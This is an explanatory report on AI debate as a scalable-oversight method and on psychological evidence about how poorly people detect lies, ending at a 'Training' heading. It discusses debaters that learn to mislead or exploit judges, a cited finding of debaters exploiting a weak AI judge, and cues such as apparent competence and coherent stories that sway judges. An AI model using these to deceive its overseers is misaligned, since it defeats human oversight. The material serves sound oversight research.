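# Psychological Evidence on How Well People Judge Arguments and Detect Deception, and What It Predicts for Human Judges of AI Debates

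## What does an AI debate ask of its human judge?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person, the judge, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. The usual training method relies on people to rate a system's answers, but people rate answers poorly when they cannot check them. Someone who cannot tell whether a proof is sound will end up rewarding proofs that look sound. In a debate, each system earns its reward by persuading the judge against an opponent that can win by pointing out its mistakes.

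Whether debate works depends heavily on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that nobody knew whether people are good enough at judging debates, and that machine learning researchers lacked the training to find out. They asked psychologists and other social scientists for help, and set out most of the questions that the psychological evidence has to answer.

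### The procedure

In the simplest version, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing". Developers train the systems to win this zero-sum game, much as they would train a system to play Go against copies of itself. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

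Irving and Askell illustrate the procedure with a person who wants to know where to go on holiday. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. Red objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Alaska looks like the winner until Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no reply, so Bali wins.

The two debaters have left most of the subject untouched. Red could have said that Bali is far too hot, to which Blue might have answered that this person prefers too hot to too cold. Red could then have mentioned Alaska's pleasant summers, and Blue could have pointed out that it is January. All the possible exchanges form a branching tree, and any one debate follows a single path through it. The reason for trusting that one path is that a skilled debater chooses the line it expects to do best with. If Red's best line fails,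 the others would presumably have failed too. (An amateur at Go who cannot assess a professional's moves can still watch the game and count the score at the end.)

Irving and colleagues want the judge to rule against a debater that switches its answer partway through, say from Alaska to Hawaii, even if Hawaii would have been the best choice of all. They also want a debater to win if it refutes just one of its opponent's points, however many the opponent made. They admit that people may find this unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

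### The hypothesis and the threshold

Irving and Askell hypothesize that optimal play in this game, meaning the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. Their hypothesis rests on the 2018 paper's claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. The debaters learn only to win, so the game rewards honesty only to the extent that the judge's verdicts favor it.

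A mathematical example shows how a judge could settle a question that is far too hard for them to answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge cannot count them. Bob thinks her total is wrong, so he has her give the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about twenty splits, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge needs only some addition and this one easy check to expose a false total. But if the judge gets the check wrong, the verdict on the original question will be wrong too.

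Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It should help a judge who has biases but gives them up once a debater exposes them, or one who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. But a judge with a strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it is misleading. The winning strategy with that judge is to appeal to the bias, so training would produce debaters that do so. Irving and Askell conjecture that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it.

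They have doubts about this, and call the threshold model "only intuition". The region between clear success and clear failure could be very large. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. And if there is a threshold, they do not know which side of it people are on.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, states the requirement on judges more exactly. The paper assumes that people answer at most some small fraction of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. A debate could allow for these errors by letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. The claim would then survive only if its defender had an argument robust to that many mistakes. Irving points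 out that the fraction depends on which set of questions it is measured over. People might rarely err on the questions they normally meet, yet err often on the strange questions towards which trained debaters steer.

Some evidence suggests that debaters learn to exploit a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI system as the judge. They concluded that debaters exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Word limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Because the judge was an AI system, the finding is evidence of the pressure that training creates, but it provides little evidence of how well people would withstand that pressure.

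### Weighing arguments and noticing deception

A judge might reach the right verdict either by weighing the arguments or by noticing when a speaker is trying to mislead. Weighing an argument means seeing how strongly the reasons support the conclusion, regardless of who gives them.

If debate works as its inventors hope, the judge's main task is to weigh arguments. The opponent will point out a lie, so the judge need not catch it unaided, but the judge must still recognise that the rebuttal succeeds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

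Detecting deception matters more when a judge cannot settle a dispute by weighing the arguments. Suppose Red had answered that expedited passports now take two months. A judge who can look up the waiting time will settle the matter quickly, but otherwise the judge has only one debater's word against the other's and must decide which debater seems honest. Even a judge who spotted every lie could still be misled by true statements, for instance if a debater quoted only the half of a document that helped its case.

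An honest debater can also lose because the judge misunderstands the question, rather than because a clever lie succeeds. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson who followed it live misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In a later debate, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout.

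Jurors have to notice deception and weigh arguments at the same time, as does anyone who listens to rival expert witnesses, so the courtroom is the closest everyday equivalent of an AI debate. Research on lie detection is relevant to the first task, and studies of reasoning, persuasion and prior beliefs are relevant to the second.

### How to test a judge

In 2019 AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters. For a good test, they wrote, the experimenters must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge. No debater should be able to fit a complete proof within the word limit, since the judge could then ignore the opponent. The judge must also be able to check some facts, because two people cannot usefully debate a coin toss that the judge never sees. Irving and Askell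 also wanted enough questions and participants for reliable statistics and, if possible, realistic tasks and tasks that provoke known biases. They noted that several of these goals conflict, most obviously because a question must be neither too easy nor too hard.

They also required that honesty be the *winning* strategy, which is a stronger condition than honest debaters happening to win. People who rarely lie in debates may lie clumsily, and a judge who sees through them might still be fooled by a more practiced debater.

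To study judges who know less than the debaters, experimenters usually give the debaters evidence that the judge cannot see, an arrangement called information asymmetry. Irving and colleagues described this in 2018 as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. One round could reveal at most about 1.8% of the story. Because the stories were fiction, judges could almost never answer from general knowledge.

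Hiding a text from the judge makes for a clean experiment, but it is an imperfect substitute for a debater's superior ability. A judge who was given the hidden story could just read it, whereas a judge of some future AI system might have every document and still not follow the reasoning. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid nothing from their judges. They had a strong AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, play both debaters on scientific and technical topics such as quantum computers and nuclear fusion, and recruited judges with no expertise in them. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, though the size of the gap between debater and judge is harder to state.

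Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one assigned answer and the judge can ask questions before deciding. The assigned answer is right half of the time. Michael and colleagues let their consultant write up to twice as much as each debater, so that judges had the same amount to read per round. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training from human ratings, in which one system talks to one person and may be misleading them. Consultancy differs from debate only in lacking an opponent, so if judges do no better with a debate, the opponent hasn't helped them.

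Irving and Askell wanted experiments without "tells", the involuntary signs that give a liar away, such as tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to think up a plausible lie. If a judge identifies the honest debater from these signs, debate looks successful for a reason that would not apply to AI debaters.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a game in which two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge cannot see the photograph, only rectangles that the players draw on a blank background and, at the end, a single pixel from each player. The honest player won most of the time in informal play. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because a human liar would struggle to invent details as fast as the honest player could describe real ones.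 An AI system might not have this difficulty.

One remedy is to show finished transcripts to judges who were not in the room. In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest debaters often took longer to write. The researchers withheld simultaneous opening statements, and later speeches too, until both debaters had submitted theirs.

Fluency may not be the only reason deception by AI systems is hard to detect. Irving and Askell note that a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people rate best. It could then mislead people without intending to, and would have no guilty knowledge to reveal. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that builds on their paper, notes that people can judge the trustworthiness of experts partly from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether AI systems give off similar signals. Until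 someone finds such signals, experiments on written statements are a better guide to AI debate than experiments on faces and voices.

### How to measure a judge

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Guessing between two answers gives an average accuracy of 50%, which is called the chance level. Judges may already know something about the question or believe something false about it, so a score above 50% does not prove that the debate helped. Carro and colleagues therefore had each judge answer before and after the debate.

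Accuracy alone can mislead, and an invented example shows how. A judge hears 100 statements, of which 50 are lies, and sorts them like this:

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| **50 lies** | 25 (hits) | 25 (misses) |
| **50 true statements** | 15 (false alarms) | 35 (correctly believed) |

The judge is right on 60 of the 100 statements, so accuracy is 60%. The judge also believes 60 statements when only 50 are true. Psychologists call this tendency to believe more statements than are true *truth bias*.

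Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. If the judge still catches half of the lies and wrongly doubts 30% of the truths, accuracy rises to 68% when only 10 statements in 100 are lies and drops to 52% when 90 are, although the judge's ability to tell lies from truths hasn't changed. Someone who believed every statement would score 90% on the set with 10 lies without having any such ability.

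Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates the ability from the leaning:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The judge in the table has a hit rate of 50% (z = 0) and a false-alarm rate of 30% (z = −0.52), so d′ is 0.52. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell lies from truths, and d′ does not depend on the base rate. Debate experiments have mostly recorded only whether the final verdict was right. The essay *Can we trust the judge?* proposes that judges rate each claim within a debate, which would let researchers calculate d′ for debate judges too.

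Percentages from lie-detection studies do not carry over directly to debates. In most debate experiments exactly one side is wrong, so the judge cannot believe both, and a general inclination to believe people favours neither debater. Comparing two statements is also easier than judging one at a time. Suppose an unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.52 forms a separate impression of each side and picks the one that seems more honest. Under standard signal detection theory, the judge would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 60% for single statements, before any rebuttals.

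Consultancy has no such protection against truth bias, since a judge can believe every consultant and score 50%. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using accuracy to compare consultancy with debate. They propose measuring how much better an AI system scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. If a judge believes an honest consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the advantage of honesty is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. They show that this measure is equivalent to accuracy in debates where both sides speak simultaneously, but not in consultancy.

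Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated judge is 80% confident in a verdict, the verdict is correct about 80% of the time. To encourage calibration, Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities and scored them. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability a judge gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before the penalty, a judge scores −1 for staying at 50%, −0.15 for being 90% sure and right, and −3.32 for being 90% sure and wrong. Under this rule, a judge does best on average by reporting the confidence that the debate justifies.

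## How often can people tell that someone is lying?

In psychology experiments, people judging whether a stranger is lying are right only slightly more often than if they had guessed. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

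### The evidence behind the 54%

In most of the experiments, researchers have people lie or tell the truth, usually on video, and show the statements to judges who have never met the speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements from 16 speakers, and a statement lasted 52 seconds.

Bond and DePaulo looked for every English-language report available before September 2005. The oldest dated from 1941, and 73 were unpublished. They included only studies that measured how well judges separated lies from truths, which ruled out studies with only lies or only truths. They excluded judges who had training or advice on spotting lies, knew the speaker, or had help such as a polygraph record. They also excluded anyone under 17, speakers who were playing an imaginary person, and implicit measures, in which researchers infer suspicion from a judge's other reactions instead of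 asking about lying. The 54% therefore applies to unaided adults judging strangers on the spot.

Accuracy varies little between studies. Of 292 samples in which judges classified statements as lies or truths, more than three quarters averaged above 50% correct, but fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%. The averages ranged from 31% to 73%, and varied most among samples with few judgements. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varies between studies with a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points.

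Studies differed more in how suspicious the judges were. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Overall, judges called about 56% of statements true, which is the truth bias described earlier.

### Why Bond and DePaulo call the ability nontrivial

Bond and DePaulo think that 54% makes people look worse than they are. They also express the result as a standardised difference, d, of about 0.40. For judges who sort statements into lies and truths, d is the percentage of truths they believe minus the percentage of lies they believe, divided by a measure of how much judges differ from one another. Judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, a gap of 8 points. If the spread between judges were 20 points, d would be 8/20, or 0.40. That is larger than about 60% of the effects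 in a collection of 474 topics from social psychology. (It was still a sharp downward correction, because earlier and smaller reviews had put d between 0.86 and 1.14.)

This does not mean that any particular verdict is likely to be right. A judge's score is an average over several statements, so some of the luck in single verdicts cancels out. This reduces the spread between judges, which makes d larger for the same 8-point gap. Sensitivity, d′, compares the gap with the variation in how honest individual statements seem. Bond and DePaulo's mean d′ is only 0.24, and a judge with that sensitivity can be right at most 55% of the time when half of the statements are lies. For someone who has to decide a single debate, d′ is the more relevant measure.

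### Medium, motivation and expertise

Judges do better when they have access to what the speaker says. Across the whole literature, Bond and DePaulo found these averages:

| Medium | Verdicts that were right | Statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound alone | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |

In some experiments that compared media directly, people judged more accurately from written transcripts than from silent video. Their accuracy with transcripts did not differ significantly from their accuracy with sound or with video and sound. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) also found no significant difference between media, although the researchers had expected judges who could see and hear the speaker to do worse than those with only a transcript or an audio recording. For AI debate, these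 results suggest that people who judge written statements are only slightly less accurate, if at all, for not seeing a face, though people who do see one are not very accurate either.

Speakers who have a reason to want to be believed seem less honest, whether or not they are lying. Judges believed 57% of statements from speakers with no special motivation and 53% of statements from motivated speakers. The difference appeared when judges could see the speaker but not when they could only listen. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to a stereotype that liars feel guilty and anxious, which leads people to disbelieve anyone who looks anxious, including honest people who fear that nobody will believe them.

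Professional experience did not help much either. The pooled studies included 2,842 people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, trial judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In 20 comparisons where experts and other people judged the same statements, the experts did no better (d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.06). Across the whole literature, experts were more sceptical, judging 52% of statements to be true, compared with 56% for other people.

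Prepared lies were slightly harder than improvised lies to tell from truths, which matters for AI debates because an AI debater can prepare every statement it makes. People judged 65% of statements true when they were talking to the speaker, compared with 56% when they watched the speaker talk to someone else, but accuracy did not differ significantly in controlled comparisons. Letting a judge question the debaters may therefore make the judge more trusting without making the judge better at spotting lies.

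### Truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, regards truth bias as a sensible adaptation to a world in which most people are honest most of the time, although it looks like a defect in these experiments. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he proposes that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that they usually don't even consider the possibility of a lie. Communication would hardly function without this trust, but it leaves people vulnerable to the occasional liar.

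Someone in the truth default has not yet considered whether a statement is a lie, whereas a judge with truth bias has considered it and leans towards believing the statement. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, cites evidence that people in typical deception experiments seldom think about honesty until the experimenter asks. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, notes that psychologists often have an assistant pose as a fellow participant in their experiments, and real participants almost never suspect it. Their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero, well below 54%.

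A judge in an AI debate knows that one side is arguing for a wrong answer, so the default of believing what people say should not lead the judge to accept either debater's conclusion. It might still lead the judge to accept smaller claims that a debater makes along the way, which the judge has no particular reason to question. Knowing that some statements will be lies also does not remove truth bias. *The Electrocortical Signature of Successful and Unsuccessful Deception* describes a face-to-face game in which "detectives" judged an informant's statements. The detectives knew that the informant would sometimes lie, but they still judged truths correctly more often (59%) than lies (53%). According to Levine, warning people about lies makes them catch more lies but also doubt more truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

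Levine argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that people score 54% rather than 50% because a small minority of liars are transparent, meaning that they give themselves away to nearly everyone. Most people lie well enough that judges can only guess. To see how small the transparent minority could be, suppose judges believe 61% of all statements, true or false, except those of transparent liars, whom they always catch. Without any transparent liars, judges would catch 39% of lies. To raise that to the observed 47%, about 13 liars in 100 would have to be transparent.

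For most other speakers, seeming honest has little to do with being honest. Judges tend to agree about who seems honest, so they tend to believe the same smooth liars and doubt the same awkward but honest people. A smooth, dishonest AI debater would presumably deceive many judges, and adding more would not help.

Not everyone accepts Levine's explanation of truth bias. *The Source of the Truth Bias* reports four experiments. The first three tested the idea that people believe by a quick rule of thumb and grow more sceptical when they have time to think. Bias did decline, but the amount of time available did not explain the decline. The fourth experiment supported the idea that judges believe statements that seem internally consistent. If this is right, a debater could gain a judge's trust just by telling a coherent story.

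### Accuracy depends on how many statements are lies

In 343 of Bond and DePaulo's 384 samples, exactly half of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (*Communication Research*, 2025) reanalyses their data in light of truth-default theory. It focuses on truth bias, the implications of the even split between truths and lies, and the "veracity effect", Levine's name for the finding that people judge truths more accurately than lies.

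The equal numbers matter because the average of 54% holds only for that mixture. Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed a simple formula in 2001:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

By Bond and DePaulo's figures, people correctly judge 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. If a judge did the same, overall accuracy would be about 60% when 10% of statements are lies (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%) and about 48% when 90% are lies. Bond and DePaulo give nearly the same two overall accuracy rates for settings where almost all statements are true and where almost all are lies.

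A score of 60% sounds better than 54%, but the judge's accusations are now nearly worthless. Take 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies:

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| **100 lies** | 47 | 53 |
| **900 truths** | 351 | 549 |

Only 47 of the judge's 398 accusations are correct, or about 12%. Since 10% of all the statements are lies, an accusation barely raises the chance that a statement is a lie. When half of the statements are lies, the same judge's accusations are right about 55% of the time.

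The calculation assumes that the judge catches 47% of lies and believes 61% of truths, no matter how common lies are. Bond and DePaulo doubt that these rates stay fixed in real life, because people may become warier where they expect lies, and liars may seek out places where people are trusting.

Something similar could happen in an AI debate. A dishonest debater may make mostly true statements and rely on one false statement or an omission. If the judge flags every statement that sounds dishonest, most of the flagged statements will be true.

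### When exactly one of two speakers is lying

Bond and DePaulo's percentages give a rough idea of how much it helps a debate judge to compare two speakers instead of assessing one statement at a time. The judge calls 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, so:

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28) ≈ 0.20

Under standard signal detection theory, the probability of picking the honest speaker is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 is there because the judge now compares two uncertain impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone. Here are the results for three values of d′:

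| d′ | Chance of picking the honest speaker |
|---|---|
| 0.20 (from the 47% and 61%) | 56% |
| 0.24 (Bond and DePaulo's mean) | 57% |
| 0.40 | 61% |

The 61% in the last row comes from treating Bond and DePaulo's d of 0.40 as a d′. The two measures differ, for the reasons given above, so 61% is a generous estimate. At 56% accuracy, a judge who relied only on impressions of honesty would pick the wrong debater in 44 out of 100 debates.

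These figures rest on several assumptions. The judge forms a separate impression of each speaker, and the two impressions vary independently. Impressions of liars and of honest speakers follow bell curves of the same width. The judge has no preference for either side's answer, and neither speaker rebuts the other.

Some of these assumptions don't hold in real debates. Two copies of the same AI system would write in a similar style, so the judge might be less distracted by one speaker's naturally trustworthy manner. But AI debaters may lack the habits that make some human liars easy to spot, which would lower d′. Little direct evidence exists. Bond and DePaulo found only four samples in which judges chose between a lie and a truth told by the same person, and they grouped these with other studies in which judges had some earlier exposure to the speaker.

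The biggest omission is the rebuttal, so 56% is the accuracy to expect when the rebuttals give the judge nothing to work with.

### Are the lies in these experiments too trivial?

Much of this research uses lies with little at stake. The psychologist Paul Ekman and others object that a liar with a lot to lose feels strong emotions and unintentionally shows signs of them that a student lying for an experimenter would not.

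Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have already studied more serious lies, including those told by murderers and in criminal interrogations, and that accuracy stayed within a few points of 50%. In their own comparisons, judges were right 53.9% of the time with motivated speakers and 53.4% with unmotivated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But in 20 studies that varied motivation experimentally, motivated lies were only slightly easier to tell from truths (d = 0.17).

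*A Review of Meta-analyses About Deception Detection* (Sternglanz, Morris and colleagues, 2019) describes a later meta-analysis in which Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond pooled 125 studies. These studies used statistics, rather than human judges, to separate lies from truths by several features of behaviour at once. Lies were equally detectable whether or not the speakers were motivated, and whether they talked about facts or feelings. If serious lies gave off much stronger signals, these methods should have detected them.

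Only about 12% of Bond and DePaulo's samples gave judges any special incentive to succeed. In an experiment described in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students with an incentive to be convincing recorded 200 videos in which they told the truth or lied about a news event. Online participants had an incentive to guess correctly who was lying, but they were still not much better than chance.

None of these incentives compares with the prospect of prison, so extreme stakes could still make lies much easier to detect. But that would be of little use to a judge of AI debates, because Ekman's argument depends on liars showing fear and guilt, and there is no good reason to expect signs of either in an AI system's written statements.

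### Do people detect lies without knowing it?

Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney argued in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (2016) that people notice more lies than they report. Calling someone a liar can damage a relationship and make the accuser look hasty. The researchers suggest that people therefore register lies unconsciously, and become aware of them only when being fooled would do more harm than making an accusation.

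In one experiment, people watched speakers and later saw the speakers' faces too briefly to notice them. They were then quicker to classify words about lying after a liar's face, and words about honesty after a truthful speaker's. Other studies found that observers' skin temperature fell as they watched lies, and that people who had unknowingly dealt with a liar in an economic game were less keen to meet that person again. When people explicitly judged whether someone was lying, they did better after 15 seconds of video than after 3 minutes. Judges promised a reward for accuracy scored 46%, compared with 60% for judges who thought the task was unimportant.

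Bond and DePaulo's 54% figure alone cannot refute this, because they excluded implicit measures. But Levine and Bond answered an earlier paper by ten Brinke and other colleagues in *Direct and indirect measures of lie detection tell the same story* (2014).

Levine also explains the conflicting results by the particular speakers each study used. Intuitive judgements follow a speaker's overall manner, so they are more accurate when the liars in a study happen to look dishonest and less accurate when they happen to look honest. Most studies use few speakers, so chance differences among them can produce large effects in either direction. In a 2020 study by Stel and colleagues that Levine cites, distrustful judges found truthful speakers much *more* deceitful than liars (d = −0.89 in one experiment and −2.09 in another), whereas Bond and DePaulo's average is about +0.40. Levine doubts that mistaken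 beliefs about how liars behave could cause so large a reversal, and the particular speakers are a more likely cause. A score of 60% in a single study also calls for caution, since Bond and DePaulo attribute occasional high scores mainly to random variation.

The evidence for unconscious detection is therefore weak, but the question is still open. Ten Brinke and colleagues themselves describe the effects in the experiment with faces as modest, and when they listed their theory's predictions, no studies had tested most of them. Their theory also requires the liar to show cues. Some of the cues they mention, such as missing detail and equivocal language, could appear in writing, but an AI debater can easily supply detail and use confident language.

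### Newer evidence on written messages

The transcripts in Bond and DePaulo's data record what people said aloud, whereas AI debaters write their arguments. Recent studies of machine-made text seem discouraging. In *Large Language Models as ‘Hidden Persuaders’* (2025), people who tried to tell real product reviews from AI-written fakes were right 50.8% of the time, and AI models did no better. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, covers text, images, audio and video. Overall, people did not tell fake from real significantly better than chance.

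Both studies tested whether people can tell that a machine made something, not whether they can tell that it is true. The judge in an AI debate already knows that machines wrote both sides, so recognizing machine writing would not help the judge tell the honest debater from the liar.

A meta-analysis of how people judge news comes closer to what the judge of an AI debate has to decide. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. People rated the true news as much more accurate than the false news (d = 1.12). They also erred towards doubt, as they were better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true (d = 0.32), which is the opposite of the usual truth bias.

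These participants were judging whether a claim was accurate, without having to work out whether its author was sincere, and they could compare it with what they already knew. Their results therefore don't show that people detect lies better in writing. Levine expects background knowledge to help, and notes that outside the laboratory people mostly discover lies later, through evidence or a confession. The judges in the science fiction debates run by Michael and colleagues had no such background knowledge.

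## Why is lie detection so poor, and what improves it?

People might be right only 54% of the time because they look for the wrong signs of lying, in which case they need better instruction. Another possibility is that liars give so few signs that judges need better evidence. Most of the research points to a shortage of evidence, although some recent experiments suggest that judges also fail to use some of the evidence they have.

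### Few cues separate lies from truths

A cue is an observable feature of speech, behaviour or text from which a judge might infer honesty. *Cues to Deception* (Bella DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) pooled 120 studies of 158 cues and found that most of the cues had little or no connection with lying. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a median effect of d = 0.10 for 88 behavioural cues, which means that liars' and truth tellers' scores on a typical cue overlap by 96%.

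Where people look is a useless cue to whether they are lying, but it is the most popular one. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, cite a survey in which the most common belief about liars concerned their gaze in 51 of 58 countries. DePaulo and colleagues found that liars do not look away more than other people. Fidgeting, blushing and stumbling over words were no better as guides.

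A few cues did differ between liars and truth-tellers. Liars had slightly higher voices and wider pupils. They also spoke for less time, gave fewer details, and told stories that were somewhat less plausible and less logically structured. These differences were small. For example, the correlation between lying and the number of details was −0.20, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that more detail always goes with honesty.

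Even these small effects may be overestimates. Luke's 2019 paper *Lessons From Pinocchio* used simulations to show that many published effects could be greatly inflated, because researchers tested some cues only a few times, with small samples, and positive results were more likely to be published (publication bias). In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) interpret Luke's results as casting doubt on every cue except the amount of detail.

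### The lens model

Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to find out whether lie detection is poor because of the judges or because of the cues. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised this model to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly. For example, a listener can tell whether a musician means a tune to sound angry or sad only if the musician plays differently for the two emotions. The listener's guesses must also depend on the features of the sound that differ.

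Hartwig and Bond first examined which cues judges respond to when deciding whether someone is lying. Judges may not know what sways them, so asking them is unreliable. The researchers instead gathered studies that recorded both the cues in each statement and how deceptive judges thought the speaker was. These studies covered 66 cues and 18,837 judges. The table compares some of the results with the figures for actual lying, which come from DePaulo and colleagues' data.

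| Cue | Correlation with seeming deceptive | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Plausible story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| More details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Logical structure | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

People pay little attention to eye contact when they judge whether someone is lying, despite what they say in surveys. They respond mostly to whether the speaker seems competent and whether the story makes sense. Across the 57 cues with data on both perceived and actual deception, the cues that made people seem deceptive tended to be the ones that went with lying (a correlation of 0.59). When Hartwig and Bond included only studies that measured both in the same speakers, the correlation was 0.72. Judges mostly lean in the right direction, but they overreact to cues. The average cue was nearly three times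 as strongly related to their verdicts as to the truth.

Apparent competence is a worrying exception, because it was the cue most strongly related to judges' verdicts but had almost no relation to lying, though the figure for lying comes from only 90 speakers. A capable AI system will seem competent whichever answer it defends, so a judge who relies on this cue will either find both debaters trustworthy or favour the better writer.

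Judges see many cues at once, so Hartwig and Bond's last analysis combined them. It involves three quantities:

- **R_dec** measures how well the cues predict lying. Researchers find the weighted combination of cues that best predicts which statements are lies, then correlate its predictions with the truth.
- **R_per** measures how well the same kind of formula predicts judges' verdicts.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when judges weight the cues much as the best formula would.

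If the errors of the two formulas are unrelated, a judge's accuracy, expressed as a correlation between verdicts and the truth, is the product of the three:

accuracy = R_dec × R_per × G

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

R_dec is the lowest of the three numbers, which means that lies are hard to predict from behaviour, even for a formula fitted to the correct answers. If judges learned to weight every cue perfectly, G would rise to 1, but accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If judges stayed as they are but lies became as predictable as the things people judge in other lens-model research, where the average R is 0.80, accuracy would more than double, to 0.47.

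The 0.93 is somewhat uncertain because no study measured it. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing the accuracy in Bond and DePaulo's review by the other two numbers, which came from different sets of studies. They also had to assume that the two formulas' errors were unrelated. If the errors are as weakly correlated as they are in other fields, G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Perfect weighting would then raise accuracy to about 0.27 at most, so it still holds that, on average, the weakness of the cues reduces judges' accuracy far more than their choice of cues does.

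### How far could the cues take anyone?

Hartwig and Bond's later meta-analysis, *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), measured how well formulas can classify lies from many cues at once. It pooled 144 samples with 26,866 messages, and it found motivated lies no easier to detect than others. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.52 with the truth, but this overstates their accuracy because researchers had fitted each formula to the same statements it then classified. For new statements, the expected correlation is 0.42, which corresponds to about 68% correct when half of the statements are lies.

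This is well above 54%, and it suggests that there is more information in behaviour than people extract. But no judge is in the formula's position. Fitting one requires a large set of statements made in similar circumstances, with someone already knowing which are lies. Even then, it misclassifies about a third of new statements. (Hartwig and Bond left out machine-learning methods, which might do better.)

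The formulas combined between 2 and 255 cues, and those with more cues were no more accurate. The strongest single cue in a sample typically had a correlation of 0.43 with lying, compared with 0.52 for the full combination before any correction for overfitting.

### Training

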